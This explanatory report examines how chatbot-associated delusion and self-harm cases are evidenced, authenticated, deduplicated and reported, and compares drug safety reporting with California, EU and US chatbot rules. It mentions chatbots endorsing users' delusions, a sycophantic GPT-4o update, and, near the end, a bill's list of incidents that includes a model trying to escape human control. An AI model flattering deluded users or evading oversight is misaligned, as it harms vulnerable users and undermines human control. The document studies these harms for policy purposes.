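People are unlikely to remember their hours of use accurately, but a checker can estimate them reasonably well from a log with times. The checker can sort the messages by time, treat any gap of more than, say, 30 minutes as the end of a session, and add up the sessions. This would identify the eight-hour sessions that the King's College London researchers counted as intensive use. Counting messages is a poor substitute. The largest log in the Stanford collection averages about 208 messages a day over 583 days, counting both sides, but that average could come from months of light use followed by weeks of almost constant use.

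### Authenticating a chat log

A screenshot is the easiest form of log to fake, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking the picture. Cropping is probably a bigger problem. A user can tell a chatbot to play a cult leader and then capture only the reply. Some products also let users edit the chatbot's replies. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, allowed this but marked the replies as "edited", according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024). Cropping out that label would hide the change. Lawyers for two Texas families said the logs they cited contained no edited replies. The simplest check on a screenshot is to ask the user to open the conversation on a video call and scroll up.

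Text copied into a Word or PDF file is easy to alter. Without times and model names, the main way left to check it is to compare its content with known facts, such as the date of a news event it mentions. The eight Stanford logs in these formats hold about 6% of the messages, but because the study averages over donors, they can carry up to 42% of the weight in its main percentages. There is no sign that any donor altered anything. Still, it would be easy and useful for Moore and colleagues to recalculate the averages from the 11 dated logs alone.

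Shared links are harder to fake because the page is on ChatGPT's own site. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can share a conversation or just one reply. For personal accounts, the link opens a snapshot, which leaves out later messages unless the user updates it. It can therefore end just before a reply that corrects earlier ones. The snapshot is anonymous by default, so it doesn't establish whose conversation it was.

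The user can also delete the link, so a checker needs to save a dated copy. (*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* saved every article as a PDF for a similar reason.) A personal account export lists shared links with the IDs of the conversations they came from. Anyone with both the link and the export can confirm that they match and read the rest of the conversation.

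A full account export is much better evidence than any of these. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a user who requests one in the settings gets a download link within about seven days. The link works for 24 hours, and only for someone signed in to the same account. But the downloaded conversations are ordinary data files that anyone can edit, and OpenAI's instructions mention no digital signature that would reveal a change.

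A forger would still have to give an invented reply a place in ChatGPT's branching tree of messages, a time that fits between its neighbours, and the name of a model that existed on that date. For example, a GPT-5 reply dated June 2025 would expose the forgery, because OpenAI released GPT-5 that August (Fortune, 2025). If doubts remain, the checker can watch the user request and download a second export, then compare it with the first. The tree also records replies that the user rejected, so a checker can see how many the user rejected before getting an alarming one.

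Deleted chats are harder to detect because the signs are indirect, such as a week with no messages in the middle of months of daily use, or a relative's screenshot of a conversation that is missing from the export. The export also cannot show who was typing if several people used the account.

Bereaved parents may be unable to get an export because they may not have access to their child's account, email or phone. If they sue, a court can order the company to produce its own records, which may include information that users never see. Fortune reported that in the Raine case, OpenAI's systems had classed 377 messages as self-harm content, which screenshots of the chats could not have shown. That count depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's classifier.

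The company has as much interest in the outcome as the family does, so its records are not neutral either. But if the family has its own copy, lawyers can compare the two, and a missing or altered message would be very damaging to whichever side was responsible. In the Raine case, OpenAI publicly objected to the family's selection of quotations, which is different from saying that they were false. OpenAI also limited what it quoted publicly, so anyone who reads only the public filings sees two selections from the same log.

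### What existing projects checked

The Stanford team had two kinds of corroboration. Journalists had investigated some of the donors' stories before referring them, and Moore and colleagues report that this work confirmed the events described in the logs. Researchers also interviewed many of the same people for the companion study by Yang and colleagues, and the interviewees' accounts matched the logs. Moore and colleagues don't say how many donors either check covered, but the companion study included only nine people, so at least ten of the 19 donors were not interviewed for it.

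The journalists' reporting is probably a stronger check than an interview with the person who donated the chat log. A reporter who talks to the donor's wife and employer hears from other people who saw the events. Interviewing the donor adds no new witness, and a donor who has reread the log will naturally give an account that fits it.

Morrin and colleagues could not check any of the 185 Human Line reports because the project had removed names and contact details for privacy. A detailed made-up report would have passed their screening. The Human Line Project is better able to check, since its form for relatives asks for a name. It could pick 20 reports at random, contact the people who sent them and ask each for one supporting document. If the documents supported all 20 reports, the share of false reports would probably be below about 14%. However, some people would refuse or fail to reply,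 and the project could not assume that their reports were true.

The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers searched hospital records. A clinician has met each patient, so there is little doubt that the person exists and was ill. But the notes may have only a line or two about what the patient did with the chatbot, usually repeating what the patient or a relative said. The Stanford logs contain the conversations but no diagnoses. Only a few published single cases include both a diagnosis and the conversations.

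People can lose this distinction when they summarise the evidence. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Reiter sensibly thinks that published case reports are more accurate than public lists of incidents, and that data from health providers are the best way to get a representative picture. But he also says chatbot use harmed the 38 Danish patients, which the notes can't establish.

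### Several sources, one person

Two sources that agree may describe the same people. The Human Line Project gave reports to King's and logs to Stanford, and Moore and colleagues thank Etienne Brisson and Allan Brooks for connecting them with participants. One person could therefore appear in the King's reports, all three papers based on the Stanford logs, the interviews and a newspaper.

Belief in a conscious AI was common in both studies. Even if every Stanford donor had also filled in the Human Line form, they would account for only about a tenth of the 185 reports, too few to produce the King's result on their own. But the Stanford study would then add no new people. Neither team has published how many people took part in both. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the logs as a closer look at the same group than as independent confirmation.

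Cases that reach the news get repeated in other sources. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to deluded and distressed users, has a table of cases from press stories, litigation and clinical literature. One is almost certainly that of Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. His case is already the subject of two lawsuits.

Medicine also gets duplicate reports. RxISK's *Do healthcare professionals and patients provide the same kind of information* (2026) explains that in Norway, a patient, a clinician and a relative can each report the same side effect. Analysts have to merge these reports before counting, but the separate accounts help them judge whether the drug was responsible. Similarly, if a son and his mother both report his case, it is better to link their reports and count them as one case than to delete one, because he may know what the chatbot wrote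 and she may know when he stopped sleeping.

### Matching reports without names

Drug safety researchers have worked for years on finding duplicates among anonymous reports. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the latest methods, developed for VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of 44 million reports about medicines and vaccines. The program considers only pairs of reports that share at least one drug and a broad type of reaction. It compares details such as age, sex, dates and the exact reactions. Matches raise the pair's score, rare ones more than common ones, and mismatches lower it.

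Rare matches count for more because unrelated reports seldom share them. Suppose that a proportion *p* of all reports name a certain product. If two reports describe the same case and nobody made a mistake, the chance that both name it is *p*. If they are unrelated, it is *p* × *p*. Dividing the first by the second gives the effect of a match:

odds of a duplicate after the match = odds before × (1 ÷ *p*)

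In the King's data, 126 of the 185 reports involve ChatGPT and seven involve Claude, so a match on ChatGPT multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, while a match on Claude would multiply them by about 26.

The 95 first-hand reports and 90 second-hand ones can be paired in 8,550 ways. If ten of these pairs describe the same person, the starting odds that any given pair does are about 1 to 850. If both reports name ChatGPT and come from North America, the odds improve to about 1 to 400. If any given age appears in one report in 40, a matching age improves them to about 1 to 10, so most pairs that agree on all three details would still describe two different people.

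Other details are often missing. The researchers knew the sex of only six of the people who reported on themselves, and the date of onset for only 33. Many of the known dates fall in the middle two quarters of 2025, so matching dates are weaker evidence of a duplicate than they would be if the cases were spread out. The free-text answers are more useful for finding duplicates, since two people rarely invent the same machine or write to the same official. The King's team had those answers when it removed duplicates, but it does not report how many it found.

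Even with VigiBase's standard codes for drugs and reactions, mistakes are common:

| | Drugs | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs that were true duplicates | 54% | 92% |
| Known duplicates that the program found | 40–86% | 80–85% |

For drugs, 46 of every 100 pairs the program flagged were separate cases, and it missed between 14 and 60 of every 100 known duplicates, depending on the test set. An older method did worse, as 41 of every 100 pairs it flagged were true duplicates, compared with 54 for the newer program. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which developed the newer program, tells users that its matches are only suspected duplicates.

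*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* uses a narrower rule to find duplicates within and between four large databases. It looks for reports that match on every compared field, or that differ only by one missing element or a single character. That should work well when someone sends the same report to two agencies, but it would miss duplicate reports from a mother and son who describe the same episode in different words.

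Chatbot researchers have a simpler option because one organisation, the Human Line Project, collected so many of the cases. Before removing names, it could give each person a random case number and attach it to every form and log it passes on. King's and Stanford could then count the people who appear in both their datasets without learning who they are.

### Grading an invented report

Suppose that a woman reports on her brother, a 41-year-old engineer. She writes that he talked to ChatGPT every night for three months, came to believe that he had invented a perpetual motion machine, lost his job and went into hospital. A collector could grade each of her claims separately. The four grades below are only an illustration, not an established scale:

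- **Claimed:** someone has reported it.
- **Documented:** the reporter has supplied a record that supports it.
- **Corroborated:** a source that does not depend on the reporter confirms it.
- **Clinically confirmed:** a clinician who examined the person confirms it.

At first, everything is claimed. The sister then sends five screenshots and a dismissal letter, so the conversation and the job loss are now documented. The employer confirms the letter. Her brother, now well, joins a video call and downloads his account export while the collector watches. He also allows the hospital to confirm his diagnosis.

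| Claim | Evidence | Grade after checking |
|---|---|---|
| The brother exists | Video call | Corroborated |
| He lost his job | Letter, confirmed by the employer | Corroborated |
| ChatGPT endorsed his machine | Full export | Corroborated |
| He used it every night for three months | Export has messages on 61 of 92 nights | Partly wrong |
| He was delusional | Hospital diagnosis of mania with delusions | Clinically confirmed |

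The fourth claim does not fit any of the grades, so a real scale would need a way to record that a check contradicted the report. The sister was probably not lying. She may have seen him at the computer on most nights and assumed the rest. A single grade for the whole report would either hide this error or lower the rating of well-supported claims.

The hospital's notes also record that he had stopped taking lithium, a drug that prevents mania, three weeks before his first delusional message. This doesn't change any of the grades, but it is another possible explanation for his illness. If he later fills in his own form, a collector who doesn't link it to his sister's will count the same case twice. Even if the two reports are linked, they would only weakly corroborate each other, since he and his sister have presumably talked about what happened.

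## Privacy and consent

The collector checked the invented report about the engineer by watching him download his whole account and confirming his diagnosis with the hospital, both with his consent. Many people in real case reports never gave consent, and some don't know that a report about them exists.

### What a log reveals

Unlike a hospital note, which contains what a clinician chose to write down, a chat log contains whatever the user typed, often in the belief that nobody else would read it. Moore and colleagues summarise their 19 donors' logs, and three of these summaries together mention sexual role-play, the drug DMT, disputed psychiatric diagnoses and a plan to kill a company's employees. People who use a chatbot for work may also have pasted in contracts or customers' details. Stored logs could be used as legal evidence against donors who made threats or admitted to using drugs.

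Logs also describe other people. The Danish student uploaded about 200 pages of his diary, which presumably mention his family and friends. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband will describe him, perhaps in detail, and she cannot consent for him. Researchers can't realistically track down everyone a user has mentioned, so they usually only replace the names.

### Why removing names is not enough

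Some of the Stanford donors had already given their logs to journalists and appeared in prominent news stories. Moore and colleagues replaced names, but their paper includes a summary of each case and many word-for-word quotations. Someone who remembers a news story could recognise a summary from the person's belief and the outcome of the case. A quotation is even easier to trace if the donor or a newspaper has put the same sentence online, where a search engine can find it. Paraphrasing would reduce the risk but lose the exact wording, which is the main reason for collecting logs.

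Short reports can identify people too. Five of the 185 people in the King's College London data lost custody of a child. If one of them is 43, and any given age appears in about one report in 40, the chance that another of the five is also 43 is only about 10%. An ex-husband who guessed that his former wife was in the data could probably find her row and see whether she had been suicidal.

Morrin and colleagues write in their methods that the Human Line Project removed "all direct and indirect identifiers" before sending them the reports. This can't be literally true, because they report ages, genders and continents, which are indirect identifiers. Their abstract mentions removing only direct identifiers, which is probably more accurate.

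The Danish researchers hid every count below five. If they had reported that a single patient had a particular problem, a colleague or neighbour might have guessed who it was. Readers can subtract the published counts from the total of 38 to find that the seven hidden categories contain 16 patients, but they can't tell how many are in each. If only one category had been hidden, subtraction would have revealed its count, so the researchers would have had to hide a second.

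The King's team published counts as low as one, including one report from Africa and one second-hand report about a minor. These counts reveal very little in a summary table. Releasing the data with one row per person would reveal much more, because the row marked "Africa" would also give that person's age, diagnosis and losses.

### Who can agree

A person with psychosis may still be able to consent, and clinicians judge that ability for a particular decision at a particular time. But delusions can distort the decision, so that someone with paranoid beliefs may refuse to share anything, while someone with grandiose beliefs may be far too willing. Two of the 19 Stanford users felt a need to take their discoveries to the media, security agencies or scientific institutions. A person in that state might see a university's request for chat logs as long-awaited recognition and think they were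 agreeing to a review of their theory.

Asking for consent after the person has recovered is safer, as happened with the Danish student. A project could also accept a log during an episode, store it unread and ask again some months later, though it would lose the cases of people who never reply. People also need a way to withdraw consent. The King's researchers received no contact details, so anyone who regretted a report would have to ask the Human Line Project to withdraw it. Unless the project had kept a list linking names to reports, nobody could find the right one to delete. Random case numbers would solve this problem and also help researchers spot duplicates.

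Ethics committees generally want both a parent's permission and the child's agreement before a child takes part in research. Nearly all the King's reports about people under 18 came from the young people themselves. Requiring a parent's signature would probably have lost most of these reports, since teenagers who hide their chatbot use won't ask for one. Using their short answers without names seems reasonable. But a full log may contain things the parents don't know, such as the child's sexuality or abuse at home, and if a researcher asks the parents for the log, the parents may want to read it first.

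The dead cannot consent, and European data protection law lets each country decide whether to protect their data. Denmark protects it for ten years after death. Relatives usually decide for the dead, but they may disagree. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and both estates are suing OpenAI. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history after user commits suicide*, his mother's family has recovered only some of his chats and accuses the company of withholding the rest. Her family has an obvious interest in reading them, but because he killed her, it is hard to argue that they can consent for him.

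Courts can order the release of chatbot conversations without anyone's consent. The news agency Canadian Press reports that a judge ordered the release of the dead Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations over the objections of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Families who go to court also lose control over what becomes public. Bloomberg Law reported that after Adam Raine's parents quoted his messages, OpenAI made his earlier suicidal thoughts public.

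### Reports about someone who has not agreed

The Human Line's form for relatives has no question about whether the affected person knows of the report or agrees to it. Many affected people would refuse consent because they don't believe they are ill.

The main argument for accepting second-hand reports is that the evidence would otherwise leave out many of the people who are most ill. Without them, the King's study would have lost 56 of its 102 cases with delusions and all four deaths. Relatives are also describing part of their own lives. It would be strange if a mother whose son has stopped speaking to her needed his permission to share any of her own experience.

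The argument against second-hand reports is that they can hurt the people they describe, who have no chance to correct them. Thirty-five of the King's reports describe persecutory beliefs. If a man thinks his wife is informing on him and then discovers that she has reported his mental state, her report confirms part of his delusion. The reporter may also be wrong, or have a motive to mislead. Many of the second-hand reporters were partners or former partners, and some may have been divorcing. Daily Journal's *California's companion-chatbot law may be creating discoverable records in family law cases* (2026) raises the possibility that records created under an earlier state law could become evidence in divorce cases. A report to a support group could presumably become evidence too.

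The case for accepting short second-hand reports without names seems stronger than the case for refusing them. Harm to the affected person is unlikely if the collector keeps the report confidential, whereas refusing these reports is certain to lose half the evidence on delusions. Because this argument depends on confidentiality, the collector should not pass a second-hand report on to a journalist or lawyer without asking the affected person.

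Chat logs need a stricter consent rule than relatives' observations. A wife can describe what she saw without opening her husband's account. If she copies his chat log without his permission, she gives researchers months of his private thoughts, which she had no right to share, and in some countries she may have broken the law. Researchers should wait for the husband's consent, even though some people will never give it.

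### What the safeguards cost

The three largest projects protect people in different ways, and each method makes the results harder to check or reuse.

| Project | Safeguards | Cost in checking | Cost in reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's reports | Support group removes names and contact details; free text stays private | Researchers cannot confirm a diagnosis or ask a follow-up question | Others can request only coded data, under a signed agreement |
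| Stanford logs | Support group removes identifiers from the logs it passes on; full logs stay private | No age, sex or diagnosis for those donors | Others get the code and the labels, but not the messages |
| Danish records | Counts under five hidden; the law waives consent | Nobody asks the patients whether the notes are right | Others cannot add the small categories to their own counts |

The King's restriction on free text prevents outsiders from rereading the reports to check the ratings of delusions, on which the two raters often disagreed. Morrin and colleagues will consider requests for the coded data, but those data contain the ratings that are in doubt. The researchers could let an outside clinician re-rate a random sample at King's under a confidentiality agreement, which would test the ratings without releasing any text.

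At Stanford, the safeguards depend on how a log arrived. Moore and colleagues do not describe anyone removing identifiers from logs uploaded through the survey before the researchers received them, so the researchers probably saw those donors' names before their program replaced them. This intrudes more on donors' privacy, but it also lets researchers contact them or check their stories.

Without the Danish waiver, the researchers would have needed consent from almost 54,000 patients. Many would not have answered, and paranoid patients might have been especially likely to refuse. Searching everyone's records avoided this bias, but the patients had no say in whether their records were used.

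### A user's right to the log

ChatGPT users can export their own history, but not every chatbot allows this, and an export may be incomplete. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives users two legal rights that apply even if the company offers no export feature. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

Under the *right of access*, a user can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company normally has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. The request can cover conversations, saved memories and any safety flags linked to the user's account, such as those OpenAI's systems put on Adam Raine's messages.

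The *right to data portability* is narrower. It entitles users to a machine-readable copy of the data they provided to the company. The user's own messages clearly qualify. A company could argue that the chatbot's replies do not, but the user could still request them under the right of access, since they contain a lot of information about the user.

Data portability could be very useful to researchers because a user can ask the company to send their data directly to someone else. If OpenAI sent a log straight to a university, the donor could not edit it first. But the company only has to do this where it is "technically feasible", which gives it an easy reason to refuse.

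Both rights belong to the user. A mother cannot use them to get her adult son's log unless he authorises her, and a researcher cannot use them at all. The company may also withhold passages whose disclosure would violate someone else's rights, and it cannot hand over what it has already erased.

Researchers also need logs from large numbers of people, including those who came to no harm, and these rights can't easily provide them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This access covers only services that the European Commission has designated, and it isn't meant for retrieving a named person's conversations. Moore and colleagues want companies to use secure repositories to share anonymised data on harmful cases and on borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The borderline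 cases would be especially valuable because support groups and hospitals rarely see them.

### Deleting conversations and keeping evidence

Deleting a conversation is the simplest way to protect it, but then nobody can investigate it. California lawmakers came close to requiring deletion for children in SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the June version defined an "ephemeral mode" in which the company would permanently delete a conversation from its systems within 48 hours. This mode would have been the default for every child unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember earlier conversations.

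Such a rule protects users because hackers can't steal a deleted conversation, advertisers can't use it, and a parent's lawyer can't obtain it in a custody case. A teenager could ask about an abusive father without leaving a record for him to find. When a judge made OpenAI give newspapers 20 million conversations, the ones it had already deleted could not have been among them.

Under a 48-hour deletion rule, a company would have no record of a user's conversations two days after her death, even if she had talked to the chatbot every day for three months. Mathias Habib's family in Lebanon waited three months to hear from the police, and the rule would have erased the company's records long before they found a lawyer. A family might still have screenshots, but these are the easiest evidence to fake. Companies would also lose evidence, since OpenAI could not have argued that ChatGPT directed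 Adam Raine to help more than 100 times if it had deleted his messages after two days.

The trade group TechNet objected to the June version, mainly because it thought the default was too rigid for general-purpose chatbots that a 17-year-old might use for schoolwork.

The bill became law on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law, apparently named after Adam Raine. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires companies, from 1 July 2027, to stop chatbots by default from using a child's earlier conversations in later ones. Companies may still store the conversations. This is better than an ephemeral mode, which the law does not include, because it limits what the chatbot can do with a child's history without destroying the record.

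The law also requires companies to preserve some records. If a company has warned a parent about an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on the conversations, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in a form that can be exported. It may not delete the child's account during that time, and parents can still request the child's data under California's general privacy law.

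This still leaves large gaps. The duty covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, so a company could delete the months of ordinary chats that came before, and an investigator could not see how the conversation had changed. It doesn't cover adults, or delusions or dependence without self-harm, so it would not have preserved anything in the cases of Ms. A or the Danish student. When a company detects an imminent risk, it may connect the child to a helpline instead of warning a parent, and if it never learns what happened next, the duty to preserve the conversation does not seem to apply.

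Lawmakers could close most of these gaps by requiring companies to keep all logs sealed for a fixed period, say a year, and to open them only for the user, a parent or a court. This would protect users less well than deletion, because a sealed log can still leak or be released by court order. Adults should probably be able to opt out. Some people who recover from an episode will want to delete everything out of shame, and the GDPR generally gives them the right to have their data erased. A support group could suggest that they first export the log and keep it somewhere safe, since they may later want to show it to a doctor.

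## How reporting works for medicines and what chatbot companies must report

Drug manufacturers in the United States must report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, and keep records for ten years of every side effect they learn about. The rule is in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. No US law puts a comparable duty on chatbot companies, although California has enacted parts of one and members of Congress have proposed others.

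### One report about a medicine

In an invented case, a 34-year-old man starts taking a new sleeping pill, becomes manic nine days later and goes into hospital. His wife phones the manufacturer.

The company first checks whether the call contains enough for a valid report. According to the trade site PharmaNow, the European Union's guidelines require four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The wife's call has all four. She doesn't have to give her husband's name, because an age or sex is usually enough to show that the report concerns a particular person. If she had said only that the pill was making people manic, there would be no identifiable patient, and the company would have to ask her for details before submitting a report.

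The company then works out its deadline. Under the US rule, a harm is *serious* if it involves death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. It is *unexpected* if the drug's label doesn't list it. The man is in hospital and the label doesn't mention mania, so his case is both, and the company has 15 calendar days from the wife's call to report it. It can send less urgent cases in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The European deadline for serious reactions is also 15 days. Since September 2025, the EMA (European Medicines Agency) has automatically notified companies how well they are meeting its deadlines.

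The US rule covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", so the mania counts even if the company doesn't believe the pill caused it. A company can report a case while denying that its drug was responsible. Calling delusions "AI-associated" likewise leaves the question of cause for later.

The report has fields for the dose, the dates of treatment, other medicines, earlier illnesses and the lot number, which identifies the batch. It also has fields for whether the harm faded when the patient stopped taking the drug (*dechallenge*) and whether it came back when he started again (*rechallenge*). If the wife doesn't know the dose, the company must try to find out, and must record its attempts if they fail. The company replaces the patient's name with a code and gives the case a number that stays the same in every follow-up report.

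Someone also has to translate the wife's description into standard terms. The FDA uses the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), an international list of medical terms. The wife may report that her husband was "flying" and his doctor may write "manic episode", but a search for mania should find both reports.

The wife or the doctor could have written to the FDA directly, but such reports are voluntary and comparatively few people send them. Older FDA slides show that 95% of reports came through manufacturers and only 5% directly from patients and clinicians. The system therefore depends heavily on the company's duty to pass on the reports it receives.

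The FDA has been handling about six million reports a year on all the products it regulates. It is merging the seven databases that held them into one that publishes new reports in real time. The public can't see the written account of what happened to each patient, but the agency's reviewers can. According to the FDA, the reviewers use these accounts to remove duplicates and check each case against a uniform definition of the illness. If they conclude that the pill probably causes mania, the agency can change the label, restrict the drug's use, warn the public or, in rare cases, take the drug off the market, as the FDA's *MedWatch, Your Report Can Make a Difference* explains. It can also withdraw approval from a company that fails to report.

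### The same steps for a chatbot

The Utah mother who complained to the FTC about ChatGPT could not find a phone number for OpenAI. If she had called a drug manufacturer about one of its pills, the company would have had to assess her call and report it. US law would not have required OpenAI to do either, even if she had reached it.

| Step | Medicine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Name and lot number | Usually only a name such as "ChatGPT", unless there is a full log |
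| Dose and duration | Dose, frequency and dates | Hours of use from a log with times, or a guess from memory |
| Outcome | Standard MedDRA terms | Each project's own categories |
| Who must report | The manufacturer | Nobody in the US |
| Who receives the report | A national regulator with a shared database | Support groups, researchers, the FTC, journalists or lawyers |
| Who can act on it | The regulator or the manufacturer | The company, or a court after a lawsuit |

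The outcomes would be the easiest part to improve. MedDRA already has terms for delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. The King's College London and Stanford teams could have used them alongside their own codes so that readers could compare the two collections directly.

Two parts of the drug rule suit chatbots well. The rule counts harm from drug withdrawal as an adverse event, so a similar rule for chatbots would cover the FTC complaint about harm from losing GPT-4o. It also gives the development of drug dependency as an example of an event that can be serious even without a hospital stay. A similar provision would give chatbot companies a reason to record dependence.

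Other parts of the medicine rules are harder to apply to chatbots. A drug's label lists its known side effects, so the manufacturer can tell which problems are new. Chatbots have no such official list. Until someone writes one, a chatbot company following the same rule would have to treat every serious harm as unexpected and report it within 15 days.

Chatbots also change much more often than drugs. A manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before it makes a major change to a drug, whereas OpenAI could release its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and begin withdrawing it within days. A useful report would therefore need the date and time of the conversation, so that the company could match them with its release records.

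Chatbots also have far more users than most drugs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, which is only one of their uses. A doctor who sees two patients with the same rare reaction to a new pill has good reason to suspect the pill, but many people who become psychotic will have used a chatbot simply because so many people do.

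The most important difference is that the chatbot company has the full record of exposure. The maker of the sleeping pill doesn't know whether the man took it every night, and has to rely on what he or his wife remembers. OpenAI's records can contain every message he sent, when he sent it and which model replied, along with the same information about users who stayed well. A drug company would have to run an expensive study to get anything comparable.

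However, the company usually doesn't know what happened to the user. If a man stops writing to ChatGPT, he may be in hospital or may just have lost interest. His wife knows which, but she has probably never seen his messages. The most informative report would combine her account of the illness with the company's record of his use, but at present neither has to help the other produce one.

### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

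Some chatbots could fall under existing rules for medical devices. American device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, so a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would generally qualify. ChatGPT doesn't qualify, because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant, even though some people use it as a therapist.

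An FDA advisory committee is considering how to oversee mental health tools that use generative AI, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. When the committee met in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any such device. The device rules are therefore little help to the people in the known case reports, nearly all of whom used general-purpose or companion chatbots. The rules may even give companies a reason to say as little as possible about mental health in their marketing.

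The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some medical ones but generally not ordinary chatbots. Their providers must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

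The other duty is more relevant to ChatGPT. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to a person's health, so a suicide or a stay on a psychiatric ward could qualify.

But an event counts only if the AI directly or indirectly led to it, and the developer judges first whether it did. OpenAI denies in court that ChatGPT was to blame for Adam Raine's death. A company in that position is unlikely to tell a regulator that its model led to the same death. The drug rule avoids this problem by requiring the report whether or not the manufacturer accepts blame.

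### What California requires

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a critical first step towards measuring the costs and benefits of regulation. It sets out four choices in designing such a system: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. California has since passed two laws on companion chatbots, and their requirements differ greatly from the drug rule on these points.

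The state defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Customer service bots, video game characters and standalone voice assistants are exempt. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company advertises it, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT could well fall under it.

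The governor signed the first law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on 13 October 2025. From 1 July 2027, companies must send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it will cover their protections against suicidal thoughts and how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The reports can't include personal information, and the office must publish data from them.

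These figures will be hard to interpret because they count referrals rather than harms. If a company counts each referral separately, a case like Adam Raine's could add more than 100 to the total, and the total wouldn't show that he died. A year-to-year rise could mean that more users were suicidal, the company had more users, or its detection had improved. The figures also won't include someone who becomes delusional without mentioning suicide.

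The second law is SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The version from late June would have required each company to let outsiders report incidents involving risks to children and read the reports others had sent, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have required the state's Attorney General to set up a second channel for complaints. A similar bill, AB 2023, would have given outsiders only high-level summaries of other people's reports. That bill did not become law. Senators moved it to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 1119, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

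Both channels survived in the enacted text of SB 1119, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces:

- From 1 July 2027, a company that allows children to use its companion chatbot must have a public mechanism for reporting incidents about child safety directly to the company.
- By 1 January 2028, the Attorney General must have a public mechanism for consumers to complain about companion chatbots. The wording doesn't limit these complaints to children, so a wife worried about her husband could apparently use it.

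The public's access to other people's reports did not survive. Nor did two provisions about the safety audits that the law requires, one giving researchers access to audit data and the other requiring an annual public report from the Attorney General. (GovBuddy's own summary still lists the annual report, but the text has no such requirement.)

California will therefore have two places to send reports but very few rules about what happens to them afterwards. A company doesn't have to investigate a report, send it to the Attorney General or publish how many it has received. If it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, but it doesn't have to tell the state. The Attorney General doesn't have to publish complaints either, so researchers may have to obtain them through public records requests, as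 journalists did with complaints to the FTC.

The law also limits psychological harm to harm that is severe and reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child". A court might decide that this excludes a bad reaction caused by a child's unusual vulnerability, such as a family history of psychosis. Drug regulators are especially interested in such reactions because clinical trials are usually too small to find them.

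Enforcement is also weaker than for medicines. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can't sue over a missing reporting mechanism, though they can sue over several of the law's other safeguards if a violation harms their child.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice have introduced the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, which would require every chatbot company to send the FTC and the National Institutes of Health an annual count of "material adverse incidents". Despite the bill's name, the count would cover users of all ages. It would break incidents down by type, age group and what happened after the chatbot responded to a crisis, such as whether the user completed a referral.

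The bill doesn't define a material adverse incident but allows the FTC to do so, and the count depends on the agency's definition. The incident would also have to involve either a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others, or a "high-stakes decision" about something like medical treatment or money. A man who stopped taking his antipsychotic on a chatbot's advice could be counted, as could someone who spent his retirement savings on an imaginary invention. Someone who came to believe that the chatbot was conscious and withdrew from his friends probably could not be counted.

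Helpfully, companies would have to describe how they detect crises and any changes they made during the year. If the count doubled after a company installed a more sensitive classifier, readers would at least know about the classifier. But the reports could contain only aggregate, anonymous figures, so nobody outside the company could check a case or find out whether ten incidents involved ten people or one.

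The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June, has a more promising name but a different purpose. It would give developers of powerful models seven days to report certain incidents to the Department of Commerce. The listed incidents are:

- a model trying to escape human control;
- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour);
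- capabilities that could help with cyberattacks;
- capabilities that could help with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons;
- a model greatly speeding up AI research;
- near misses of any of these.

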